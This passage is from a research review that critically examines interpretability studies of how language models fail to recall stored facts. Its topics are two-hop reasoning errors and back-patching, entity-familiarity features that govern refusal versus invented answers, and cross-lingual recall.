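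Only 16% of Llama-3's errors were associated. If we match associated errors with extraction failures, this almost reverses the split that Yu and colleagues found for Llama-2. The match is imperfect, since Cheang and colleagues did not check whether the right answer was available inside the model. Their threshold, the average for correct answers, is also strict, since some correct answers necessarily fall below it. Even so, the difference is a reason not to treat either percentage as a property of language models in general.

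Altering the subject's vector, the attention from it, or the final token's vector affected associated errors much as it affected correct recall, and had weaker effects on unassociated errors. This pattern results partly from how the researchers sorted the errors, as they acknowledge for attention. They regard the other two interventions as independent confirmation, but a change to the subject's vector can reach the answer only through attention, so that result is not entirely independent. Still, the similarity is consistent with the suspicion that late heads may be working normally when a model gives a familiar wrong answer, in which case the fault would be a misleading association rather than a failure of extraction.

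The mix of error types also varied with the subject's popularity. Among subjects with the fewest Wikipedia visits, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most visited subjects, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. This is consistent with part of the original account, in which models fail to enrich obscure subjects but confuse familiar ones.

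Cheang and colleagues also treated the two types of error separately, which the earlier repair experiment had not done. They trained models to decline questions that had produced one type of error while still answering those they had got right. The models learned to decline 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones. The two types therefore respond differently to the same training, so the distinction is useful in practice even if it doesn't identify a faulty component.

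Calderon and colleagues reached a similar division without looking inside the models. In their behavioral tests, failures to recall stored facts accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and an even larger share in stronger models. Most models also did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. These results support the view that models often hold facts they fail to produce, but they can't show whether early MLPs or late attention is responsible.

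Their results also give a reason to doubt the 22.1% figure for enrichment failures in Llama-2, which amounts to about 11% of all its retained prompts. Gemma 3, a newer model with 27 billion parameters, had not stored 23% of the facts in their benchmark. It would be surprising if the older and much smaller Llama-2 lacked only half that share. ParaRel's facts may be easier, or the top 1% rule may count common words as retrieved knowledge. Researchers could check by giving Llama-2 the storage test on the same ParaRel facts. If the rule works, the model should usually pass the test on facts behind extraction failures and fail it on facts behind enrichment failures.

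## Two-step questions whose first answer arrives too late

Two-step questions let researchers check that a model has the facts it needs without first interpreting its activations. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to work out that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then recall that he married Yoko Ono. If the model gives both facts correctly when asked for them separately but gets the combined question wrong, it has stored the facts but failed to put them together. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) propose that the model sometimes identifies Lennon in such a late layer that the remaining layers can't supply the facts about him. They call each step a hop, and Lennon, who links the two, the bridge entity.

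### Filtering out shortcuts

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 questions from Wikidata and tested six models: Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion) and Pythia (6.9 and 12 billion). A model might answer "Yoko Ono" without first identifying Lennon, because her name often occurs near "Imagine". The researchers therefore removed any question that the model could answer with part of it missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". About 70,000 to 74,000 questions per model remained.

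From these they drew 202 to 595 errors per model, where the model answered each step correctly on its own but failed the combined question. They also drew 172 to 656 correct answers for comparison.

The filter removes right answers reached by a shortcut but not errors caused by one. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked for the home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia. It answered "Italy", which fits Chinaglia, instead of "England", which fits football. Such a question passes the filter because the shortcut leads to a wrong answer, but timing may have nothing to do with the error.

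### Finding where each step finishes

To see when the model identifies Lennon, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that turns an activation into text. They copied the vector at "Imagine" from one layer of the run into a placeholder at the end of a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". They tried every layer of the second prompt as a destination and sampled three continuations each time. If any of them named John Lennon, the bridge entity, they counted a success and concluded that the vector identified him.

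Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity at the end of the first step in 41–78% of cases, mostly from early layers. When the model answered correctly, Patchscopes recovered the final answer at the last word of the prompt in 71–86% of cases, usually from later layers. This order fits a two-step computation. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) also reports layer-by-layer lookup, based on probes and on patching experiments in which only one intermediate entity differed between runs.

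When the model answered incorrectly, Patchscopes still recovered the right answer from the vector at the last word in 33–65% of cases. The model may often have finished the second step and still given another answer, which would mean the first step had not come too late. Alternatively, the layers that process the second prompt may have completed the second step after Patchscopes copied the vector there.

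Biran and colleagues also blocked the last word from attending to "Imagine" over seven layers at a time. Combining this with two other measurements, they found that information generally left the first position earlier in failed runs than in successful ones, as though it had moved on before it was ready. However, they counted a block in a successful run only if the model lost the right answer, while in a failed run they counted any change in the text. The looser criterion for failed runs would tend to detect an effect in earlier layers even if the timing were the same.

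### Copying a later layer into an earlier one

The researchers' main test of the diagnosis is back-patching. They record the vector at one position in a later layer, run the same question again, put that vector into the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue as usual. If the model identified Lennon only at layer 15, a patch into layer 5 gives it another chance to use the layers in between. The patch adds no outside information, because the vector comes from the model's own failed run.

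Biran and colleagues counted an error as fixed if at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The table lists their success rates alongside the average layer at which Patchscopes first recovered the bridge entity. A model with $L$ layers has $L(L-1)/2$ possible pairs.

| Model | Possible layer pairs | Bridge entity first recovered, right answers | Bridge entity first recovered, errors | Errors fixed by some pair, patching the end of the first step | Errors fixed by some pair, patching the last word |
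|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 496 | layer 8.9 | layer 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama-2 13B | 780 | layer 7.7 | layer 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama-3 8B | 496 | layer 8.9 | layer 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama-3 70B | 3,160 | layer 27.1 | layer 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | layer 5.4 | layer 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | layer 5.0 | layer 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The bridge entity appeared later in errors than in right answers in only four of the six models, and in Llama-2 7B the difference was just 0.2 layers. In Pythia 6.9B it appeared half a layer earlier in errors, yet back-patching had its highest success rate there, at 66%. If back-patching worked by making up for a late first step, we would expect it to help most where that step was latest. These averages cover only the cases where Patchscopes could identify the bridge entity, and each model might still have a group of questions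 where it arrives late. The researchers could check by comparing the layer of arrival with back-patching success for each question.

They report that 100% of right answers survived, but they appear to have scored these by the same rule, so an answer counted as surviving if patching just one pair of layers, among hundreds, left it right. A patch between neighboring layers may change almost nothing. The 100% therefore doesn't show how many right answers a typical patch would break.

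They also did not try the reverse experiment, which would test sufficiency. In a run that would have produced "Yoko Ono", a researcher could hold the vector at "Imagine" in its early state for a few extra layers, so that it represents Lennon later than usual. If errors appeared as the delay grew, lateness would be enough to cause them.

### What searching many pairs adds

Let $c_i(s,t)$ be 1 if copying layer $s$ into layer $t$ gives the right answer to question $i$, and 0 otherwise. Biran and colleagues report

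$$\text{found by search} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{s,t}\, c_i(s,t)$$

Someone who wanted to use the repair would have to choose one pair $(s^*, t^*)$, or a rule for choosing it, before seeing the answers. The relevant rate would then be

$$\text{fixed in advance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(s^*, t^*)$$

measured on new questions. The two can be very far apart. If a different pair fixed each of 100 errors, the search would succeed on 100% of them and any single pair on 1%.

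A search also gives luck more chances. Suppose that a patch has a probability $q$ of producing the right answer merely because it disturbs the run. With $m$ independent tries, the probability of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

For $q = 0.001$, this probability is 0.1% with one pair, 39% with 496 pairs and 96% with 3,160. Real patches are not independent, because neighboring layers contain similar vectors. But even if 496 pairs were equivalent to only 20 independent tries, a 2% chance on each would give 33%. These values of $q$ are invented, and the real one surely depends on the question, since a disturbed model is more likely to produce "France" than "Yoko Ono".

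Biran and colleagues report that, in Llama-2 13B, the successful patches of the last word mostly went from upper layers into lower ones. Disturbances that merely happen to produce the right answer might show much the same pattern, since a patch into a high layer leaves few layers in which the answer can change. A matched random control would have to search as many pairs of layers as the real repair. Researchers could pick a wrong answer of the same kind for each question, such as another musician's wife, and count the questions for which at least one pair makes the model give that answer. Biran and colleagues report no such control.

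"Hopping Too Late" reports that back-patching could correct up to 66% of errors with the best choice of layers, but says it isn't a practical way to run a model. The paper predicts that having the model write out its intermediate steps would work far better.

### One pair for every question

Li and colleagues tried a version with fixed layers as a baseline for their own method. In Llama-2 7B they always copied the last word's vector from layer 12 into layer 4, a pair they chose for how much it raised the probability of the right answer. This probability rose by 120% on average. But the patch also made the model's original wrong answer more probable, so the share of questions on which the right answer was the more probable of the two fell from 59.5% to 53.0%. In a smaller model, OpenAlpaca 3B, a different pair lowered the share from 58.0% to 57.3%.

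The right answer was already ahead in 59.5% of a set of errors, which is possible because Li and colleagues identified the errors with full questions preceded by worked examples, but scored the repairs on sentences to complete and averaged the probabilities of an answer's tokens. Their percentages therefore can't be compared directly with the 42% of errors that the search fixed in the same model. Still, this pair did not help on balance, even though the researchers had picked it for its good average effect.

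*Auto-Patching* (2025) always copies layer 15 into layer 8 but varies the position. Its dataset covers every position in 1,024 two-step questions, for a total of 24,912 patched runs, or about 24 per question. Choosing a position after seeing which one produced the right answer is still a search, though a much smaller one. A usable repair needs a rule that picks the position from the question or the activations alone.

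A trained component can supply such a rule. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (*Back Attention*, 2025) added a small attention module to layer 6 that can draw on the vectors at every position from that layer and all higher ones. The model runs once, the module feeds what it has selected back into layer 6, and the model runs again. They trained only the module. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama-3 8B, and by 30 to 34 percentage points in three other models. For "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", the trained module sent the vectors at "mother" from layers 27 to 30 back to the last word.

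This is a much stronger result than a successful search, because the trained module applies the same procedure to every question. The researchers report that it adds only 0.002% to the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 160,000 parameters, which leaves little room to memorize answers. But the main comparison is with the untouched model, so some of the gain may come from training the model on what kind of answer to give. A module of equal size that could draw only on layer 6 would be a better control. The same design also raised accuracy on arithmetic, in one case from 21.1% to 88.9%, so it may help with many problems that need more computation, whatever caused the original errors.

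Any form of back-patching gives the model extra computation, which may itself improve accuracy. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) addressed this problem in models that read both images and text. The researchers expected back-patching to help with images because image information reaches a text-like form only in later layers. As a control, they applied the same patches to equivalent text prompts, which gained the same number of layers. In most settings, patching the image positions improved accuracy more than the control did for a majority of layer pairs. A similar control for two-step questions could apply the same patches to hard one-step questions, which have no bridge entity that could arrive late.

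The Ouro models studied in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) have a second pass built in. They send each input through the same stack of layers repeatedly, so nobody has to choose a pair. After the first pass, both models answered nearly every one-step question, but the smaller model failed 42% of two-step questions and the larger failed 35%. Later passes corrected some of these failures. On more natural questions, the larger model showed a weaker version of this effect, which recurred with new items, and the smaller model didn't show it. The main questions were of the form "What color is in Bob's box?", with the facts given in the prompt, so they tested whether the models could combine facts, not whether they could recall them from their weights. The comparison models without loops also differed in other ways, so the corrections can't be attributed to the looping itself.

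### Blaming particular attention modules

Li and colleagues offer a different diagnosis. They sorted the errors from 200 two-step examples in MQuAKE, a collection of multi-step questions. In 36%, the model stopped at the bridge entity, such as answering "France" when asked for a head of state. In 14%, it gave something related to the bridge entity, such as "Los Angeles" for the capital of the United States. Another 12% were shortcuts like "Italy", and in 15% the model seemed to have lost the bridge entity.

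They then applied the logit lens to one example of each type. The bridge entity first emerged in the last layer, too late to be used, only in the "Los Angeles" example. If that example is typical, lateness accounts for about 14% of the cases.

To locate the fault, the researchers ran each failing question, such as "The nationality of the author of Misery is", and separately ran its second step alone, "The nationality of Stephen King is". They then copied the outputs of attention and MLP modules from the second-step run into the failing one. Copying attention outputs at the last word, around layers 18 and 19, raised the probability of the right answer most. But these outputs come from a successful run, so they may already contain the answer, "United States".

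Their repair, CREME, applies the ROME formula to the attention module's output matrix. The edit makes the module produce, on the failing question, the output it gave for the second step alone. In Llama-2 7B, the share of edited questions on which the right answer was ahead of the wrong one rose from 59.5% to 87.5%. Full accuracy was much lower, rising from 6.3% to 18.3% on rewordings and from 29.9% to 38.3% on questions with the same first step but a different second one.

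The gain on questions with a new second step is the most informative. One edit corrected the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional Frenchman invented by Edgar Allan Poe. When asked where the creator died, the model answered "Paris" before the edit and "Baltimore" after it, although nobody had supplied the new answer. The edit may have restored Poe as the bridge entity, or it may only have replaced France with the United States, which would favor an American city over a French one.

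Editing layer 19 worked far better than editing layers 5, 10, 23 or 29. This is not independent confirmation of the location, because the edit makes the module produce the output that the locating experiment had pasted in. ROME, applied to an MLP at layer 5 of OpenAlpaca, put the right answer ahead in 98.0% of edited questions, compared with 95.3% for CREME. As with single facts, an edit could succeed outside the traced location. But ROME did worse than CREME on reworded questions, at 62.5% against 70.5%, and it had to be given the right answer.

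### Whether the diagnoses agree

Three of the groups studied Llama-2 7B, so the locations they report can be compared. When the model answered wrongly, Biran and colleagues first found the bridge entity around layer 9 at its own position and around layer 16 at the last word. Li and colleagues attribute the errors to attention at the last word a few layers later. In both accounts, therefore, the result of the first step meets the second step at the last word, in the middle layers.

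In the failed runs that Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou studied, the decisive event comes much later, around layer 28, when the last word draws on the vector at "mother". This vector represents Mozart's mother, Maria. It activates some of the knowledge that her husband was Leopold, but it raises the probability of "Maria" even more. Among 568 questions with people as all three entities, the model ranked the right answer first in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity first in 42.4%. The late layer may partly reflect the wording. In "Mozart's mother's spouse", the model can't identify Maria until it reads "mother", whereas in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" it has read both relations before it reaches the song.

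They agree only in part with Biran and colleagues about the cause. Both groups think the first result arrives late, but in the newer account the second step still runs and its result loses to a competing answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises the earlier findings differently, saying that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity the model has correctly retrieved. Each account suggests a different repair. If the model outputs "Maria" because that name outcompetes the correct answer, suppressing it at the output might be enough, without a second pass through the lower layers.

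Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether the steps have to happen in order. They applied Patchscopes to Llama-3 8B on questions it had answered correctly. On average, the bridge entity of a two-step question appeared before the answer, but in 37.2% of individual questions the answer appeared first. For four-step questions, this rose to 69.8%. If a model often answers correctly even when the bridge entity becomes readable only after the answer, a late bridge entity cannot by itself explain why the model fails. But these figures depend on the earliest layer at which Patchscopes produces a name, and Liu and colleagues warn that shallow layers can yield common names by chance. Stricter filtering changed these layers somewhat, but the inversion remained in longer questions.

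They attribute errors instead to weak recall of the later facts in shallow layers and weak selection by attention in deep ones. On this view, back-patching works because it strengthens the shallow recall. They ran no new back-patching experiment to support this, and they intervened only on questions the model had answered correctly. In their readings of the errors, the right answer was weak at the last word, as is expected whenever a model answers wrongly.

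A successful back-patch is therefore consistent with a late first step, weak shallow recall or too little computation. The groups agree that the last word matters and that models can fail to combine facts they know, but they have not established a common cause. They also used different questions and scoring rules, and none tested the rival explanations on the same errors. Li and colleagues found that some models stopped at "France" while others jumped to "Italy", which suggests that no single explanation will cover all the failures.

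## Features that signal a known entity and suppress refusal

A model that answers "Maria" instead of "Leopold" when asked for the spouse of Mozart's mother has the facts it needs. A model asked which sport Michael Batkin plays should decline, because it has apparently learned nothing about anyone of that name. If it answers "pickleball", the fault lies in whatever led it to answer instead of declining. Two groups have traced the choice between answering and declining to features that indicate whether a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified these features in Google's Gemma 2 models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) described a mechanism built around similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic.

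Ferrando and his co-workers searched for these features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and $a_j(x)$ is the strength of entry $j$, which is zero for nearly all entries on any given token. Researchers train the SAE to reconstruct $x$ closely while using few entries. They then read the texts on which an entry is active and give it a label such as "basketball". Such an entry is called an SAE feature, and adding a multiple of $d_j$ to the activations steers the model along that feature. The reconstruction always loses some information, and Paulo and Belrose reported in 2026 that retraining an SAE from another random start can change which features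 it finds.

### Choosing the two features

Ferrando and colleagues took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 complete statements about their attributes, such as a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. The labels are rough, because the model can guess a song's genre, and because an entity also counts as unknown if the model stored its facts but failed to recall them.

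They then recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each name. For a feature $j$ that might signal an unknown entity, the score was

$$s_j = \min_{t}\left(f_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}} - f_{j,t}^{\text{known}}\right)$$

where $f_{j,t}$ is the share of entities of type $t$ on which the feature is active. Taking the minimum over the four types means that a feature scores well only if it works for players, films, cities and songs alike. The researchers excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random text and kept the one with the highest score in any layer. They chose a known-entity feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features lay in the middle layers. The unknown-entity feature was active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

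As a check on entities that had played no part in the selection, they used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of the new songs on which the feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The difference has the right sign in all three models, but the unknown-entity feature missed 47% of the songs in Gemma 2 2B, and at least 41% activated neither feature. Some titles may have appeared in the training data as ordinary phrases. The check includes no known songs, so it measures the unknown-entity feature's missed detections but not its false alarms.

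The features might simply respond to names that are hard to predict from the preceding words. To test this, the researchers compared the features' activity with the predictability of each token in a large sample of web text and found correlations near zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unknown-entity feature was active on only 0.5% of tokens, and a feature that rare can't correlate strongly with anything measured over all tokens. Even if those tokens were a full standard deviation less predictable than the rest, the correlation would be only about −0.07. A better control would compare known and unknown names that are equally predictable.

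### Steering towards refusal and towards invention

The group selected the features in the base version of Gemma 2 and then used them to steer the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and added a feature's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The added vector was about twice as long as the original activation vector.

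Steering with the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, for all four entity types. Removing that feature's direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals. The researchers repeated the steering with ten random features at the same layer and strength, and concluded that the entity features do affect refusal.

The evidence that the known-entity feature causes invention is much weaker. Steering with it lowered the refusal rate only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. The group gives a striking example in which Gemma declines to answer a question about Wilson Brown, then invents an answer when the known-entity feature is turned up. But the averages suggest that this example is not typical.

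Steering strength also matters. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unknown to the model. It refused at strengths of 200, 300 and 400, called him a professional soccer player at 500, and refused again at 600. The main experiment used strengths from 400 to 550. One question is limited evidence, but it shows that stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the same behavior.

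Steering with the unknown-entity feature is not a specific repair, because it also made Gemma refuse to answer about a well-known basketball player. A useful repair would have to distinguish Barnhorst from Michael Jordan, and pushing equally towards refusal for every player cannot do that.

One experiment in Gemma 2 2B is relevant to recall itself. The late attention heads that extract attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature lowered this attention even when the entity was known. For each entity feature, the table shows how many of ten random features it had a significantly larger effect than, over 100 prompts.

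| Model | Known-entity feature raises attention more | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-entity feature did much better, beating nine of the ten. These results suggest that if the unknown-entity feature came on by mistake for a familiar name, the heads might fail to extract an attribute that was there, and the model could miss the fact. But the researchers measured attention, and did not report how many right answers became wrong or whether the feature was active when the model naturally missed a fact it had stored.

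### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey and his colleagues used a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the computation of the MLPs rather than describing activations as an SAE does. Theirs had 30 million features. They used it to draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature raised or lowered other features on one prompt. Because the graph describes the imitation, they tested it by changing the same features in the real model.

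Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "pickleball". This is reasonable for a text predictor, since the name of a sport is likely to come next. When a user asks it, as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it apologizes and replies that it has no record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the first word of the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in any user-assistant exchange directly activate this group, so refusal appears to be the default. A second group, for unfamiliar names, strengthens the first. When Michael Jordan replaces Michael Batkin in the prompt, features for known entities and known answers activate and suppress both groups, and the model answers "basketball".

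To test this, the group turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which are signs of uncertainty more than refusals. They also predicted that turning up the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question would produce a refusal, but it did not. The changes generally had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

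The researchers' intervention method also needs care because it holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so some effects on other features within those layers match the graph automatically. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important check.

### A familiar name without the fact

The researchers induced the Batkin error, but they also examined one that occurred naturally. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a senior member of the research team, it said it could not confidently name one.

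In the Batson case, the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features were active and the known-answer features were not. Turning up the known-answer features made the model invent a paper, and the effect grew with the size of the change. In the Karpathy case, several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active, though more weakly. Turning them down substantially strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually produced a refusal.

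The proposed cause is that the model recognizes Karpathy's name, and this recognition wrongly suppresses the default refusal. The model then has to produce some title, and a famous deep learning paper is a natural guess because the model associates him with deep learning.

This experiment comes closer to meeting the test of necessity than most experiments on recall, because the researchers started from a real error. However, it covers only one question, and they report no matched random control for it.

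Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their case studies come from those successes. Even then, they say, the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. The quarter covers all the behaviors they studied, from poetry to arithmetic, so it doesn't measure the share of invented answers that the familiarity account explains. They call their examples existence proofs, and the Karpathy case shows only that such an error can happen in one model, not how often invented answers arise this way.

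### Why it answered and why it was wrong

A wrong answer requires two things. The model fails to arrive at the right answer, and it answers anyway:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{no right answer}) \times P(\text{answers} \mid \text{no right answer})$$

In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly, and declines 10. Repairing its refusals might leave 5 wrong answers and 35 refusals, which is a large improvement, but the number of correct answers would still be 60. Repairing storage or retrieval would raise that number.

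The experiments on Batkin, Batson and Karpathy all change the second factor. That factor fully explains the Batkin error, because there was no fact to recall. Karpathy has written papers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku may have stored some of their titles, but turning the error into a refusal does not show whether it had. Researchers could check by asking the model who wrote each of his papers, or by using Calderon and colleagues' storage test. If the model passed, the error would also involve a failure to retrieve the title, which the familiarity account does not explain.

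The attribution graphs are poorly suited to finding that second cause because they take the model's attention patterns as given, and attention plays a large part in extracting a stored fact. The same limit would apply to the answer "Sydney". Australia is a very familiar name, so turning down the known-entity features might produce "I don't know", but there is no reason to expect it to produce "Canberra".

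In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) suppressed refusals in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, to see what the model would answer instead. He fitted a direction separating refusals from wrong answers, then steered 30 refusals away from the refusal side with a vector 0.3 times as long as the model's own activation. Sixteen became wrong answers, 12 remained refusals, and at most two became correct answers. He concludes that suppressing a refusal does not bring out hidden knowledge. But every refusal in his data concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had hardly any relevant knowledge to bring out. An informative test would use refusals about facts that the model demonstrably knows.

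More surprisingly, Kazei also did the opposite, pushing the model's activations towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered correctly. He used a vector 0.9 times the activation's length. Only 57% of the answers stayed correct and 30% became wrong, while random directions at comparable strengths had left the results unchanged. Pushing the model towards refusal can therefore stop it from giving a fact it would otherwise have given. Kazei emphasizes that most of the answers stayed correct, and he does not show that errors arise this way without intervention.

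### Is refusal really the default?

Whether a model refuses by default seems to depend on how its developers trained it. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, and it gave 402 wrong answers and only 147 refusals. In his account, this model answers by default, and questions about recent years trigger a refusal. Llama 3.2 3B, which was about as accurate overall, refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from training after the initial text-prediction stage, and notes that Meta had trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would confidently get wrong. However, a refusal rate is only indirect evidence of an internal default, because a model that answers by default could refuse just as often if its trigger for refusal were strong.

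In Qwen, the direction he found mostly controls the opening words. Steering 30 wrong answers along it towards refusal made 97% of them begin like a refusal, typically with "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% ended as one, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with such an opening, without changing its activations, produced refusals at about the same rate. Two other directions, one from a sparse autoencoder and one found by optimization, had similar effects although the three lay 50 to 81 degrees apart, so successful steering did not show which direction was the cause.

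Kazei also searched 32,768 SAE features for one that marked wrong answers and found only features for topics and phrasing. This fits the idea that Qwen produces a wrong answer through its usual process, but without the fact. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some of its own features to wrong numbers and others to confused entities. The two results may be compatible, since a feature can accompany one kind of error without marking error in general. The Qwen search also covered only one layer, with an SAE that reproduced only half of the variation in the activations. An association between a feature and errors would still need a causal test, as would one between a single neuron and errors.

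### Familiarity and refusal over many names

Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) has the best evidence on rates. He tested 12 models on Polish names, using probes and simple statistics of the activations at the end of the question. Only one model, Gemma-4-12B, refused. He then added a familiarity direction to its activations at a single layer. Pushing towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and pushing towards familiarity lowered refusals about unknown entities from 73% to zero. Unlike the known-entity feature in Gemma 2, this direction removed refusals very effectively.

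Brzezinka also examined refusals that occurred without steering. Gemma-4 declined to answer questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, and a familiarity score picked these out with an AUROC of 0.955. Among obscure and fabricated athletes, where a model is most likely to invent an answer, the score distinguished refusals from answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6, which was compatible with chance. If familiarity decided between refusal and invention, the invented answers should have come from the names that looked more familiar. Later layers predicted refusal well in these groups, so some other signal, or a later step, may decide the outcome. The groups were small, and the score summarises the whole question, so it could have missed a familiarity signal at the name itself.

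The signal can exist without any refusal in the other models. The activations of Qwen3-14B distinguished real from fabricated people, but the model answered every question, and even for the most visited tenth of the Wikipedia pages, only 16% of its answers were correct. Among real people, the score barely followed popularity in Qwen3 and Gemma-4, with rank correlations of at most 0.11, compared with 0.28 to 0.57 in models with extra training on Polish. A signal that separates real names from invented ones but not famous people from obscure ones would be little help in a case like Karpathy's, where the model has little knowledge of a real person.

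Brzezinka tested a second language by replacing the Polish question with an English one and leaving the name unchanged. A probe trained in one language kept 96 to 101% of its accuracy in the other. When the names were also new to the probe, it kept 98 to 100% in the Polish Bielik models but only 74 to 93% in Gemma-4. The signal therefore seems to depend more on the name than on the language around it. But keeping the names fixed makes this an easy test, and detecting familiarity in two languages doesn't show that the signal controls refusal in both.

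### Testing the features at their natural strength

Steering with a vector twice as long as the activation puts the model in a state that no ordinary question produces, so Che and Li (2026) reran the work on Gemma 2 2B in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* They reproduced the separation of known from unknown entities and the strong steering effect. When they set the unknown-entity feature only to values that it takes on real questions, refusals barely changed. The effect appeared only when they pushed the feature beyond that range.

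Their main measure pairs a question about a known entity, $c_0$, with a similar one about an unknown entity, $c_1$. They copy the feature's value $Z_1$ from the second into the first and compute

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\big]}$$

where $Y$ records whether the model declines. Suppose it declines 70% of questions about unknown entities and 10% about known ones, and that copying the value raises the 10% to 13%. The feature then accounts for $3/60 = 5\%$ of the difference. These figures are invented, but Che and Li likewise found that each of the two published features carried over only a small fraction of the natural difference. An unrelated refusal direction passed the same kind of test, so the test was able to detect an effect.

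Che and Li also tested a direction computed without an SAE, from the average difference between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value into questions about known entities had a strong effect, while removing it from questions about unknown entities had a weak one. The pattern was reversed in Gemma. A weak result does not rule a feature out, because other components may carry the same information. But the weak results for the two published features make their dramatic steering results poor evidence of what normally causes Gemma to refuse. Che and Li did not test Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Lindsey and colleagues noted that their interventions on it had to be unusually strong, which raises the same doubt.

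In one of their experiments, Gemma answered questions about an entity more accurately under its common name than under a rare alias, so some of its errors under the alias concerned facts it had stored and could recall. Setting the known-entity feature to its value for the common name did not recover the lost accuracy, as it should have if weak recognition of the alias caused the errors. The errors may instead be enrichment failures at the alias, which researchers could test by copying in the whole vector from the common name.

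## Facts recalled in English but missed in other languages

Changing the language of a question can make a model miss a fact, much as a rare alias did for Gemma. For example, a model might complete "The main religion in Thailand is" with "Buddhism" in English but answer the same question incorrectly in Japanese. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors to a process in which the early layers map the question into a form close to English, the middle layers recall the answer with the mechanism used for English questions, and the late layers convert the answer into the language of the prompt. The Japanese error could then arise because the middle layers fail to recall "Buddhism" or because the late layers fail to convert it into "仏教".

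The researchers tested Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model from Meta, on 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, for a total of 2,862 prompts. The facts cover ten relations, including countries' currencies, the classes of animals and the universities people attended. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the facts and prompts, and the researchers checked them by hand.

### Sorting the errors at layer 21

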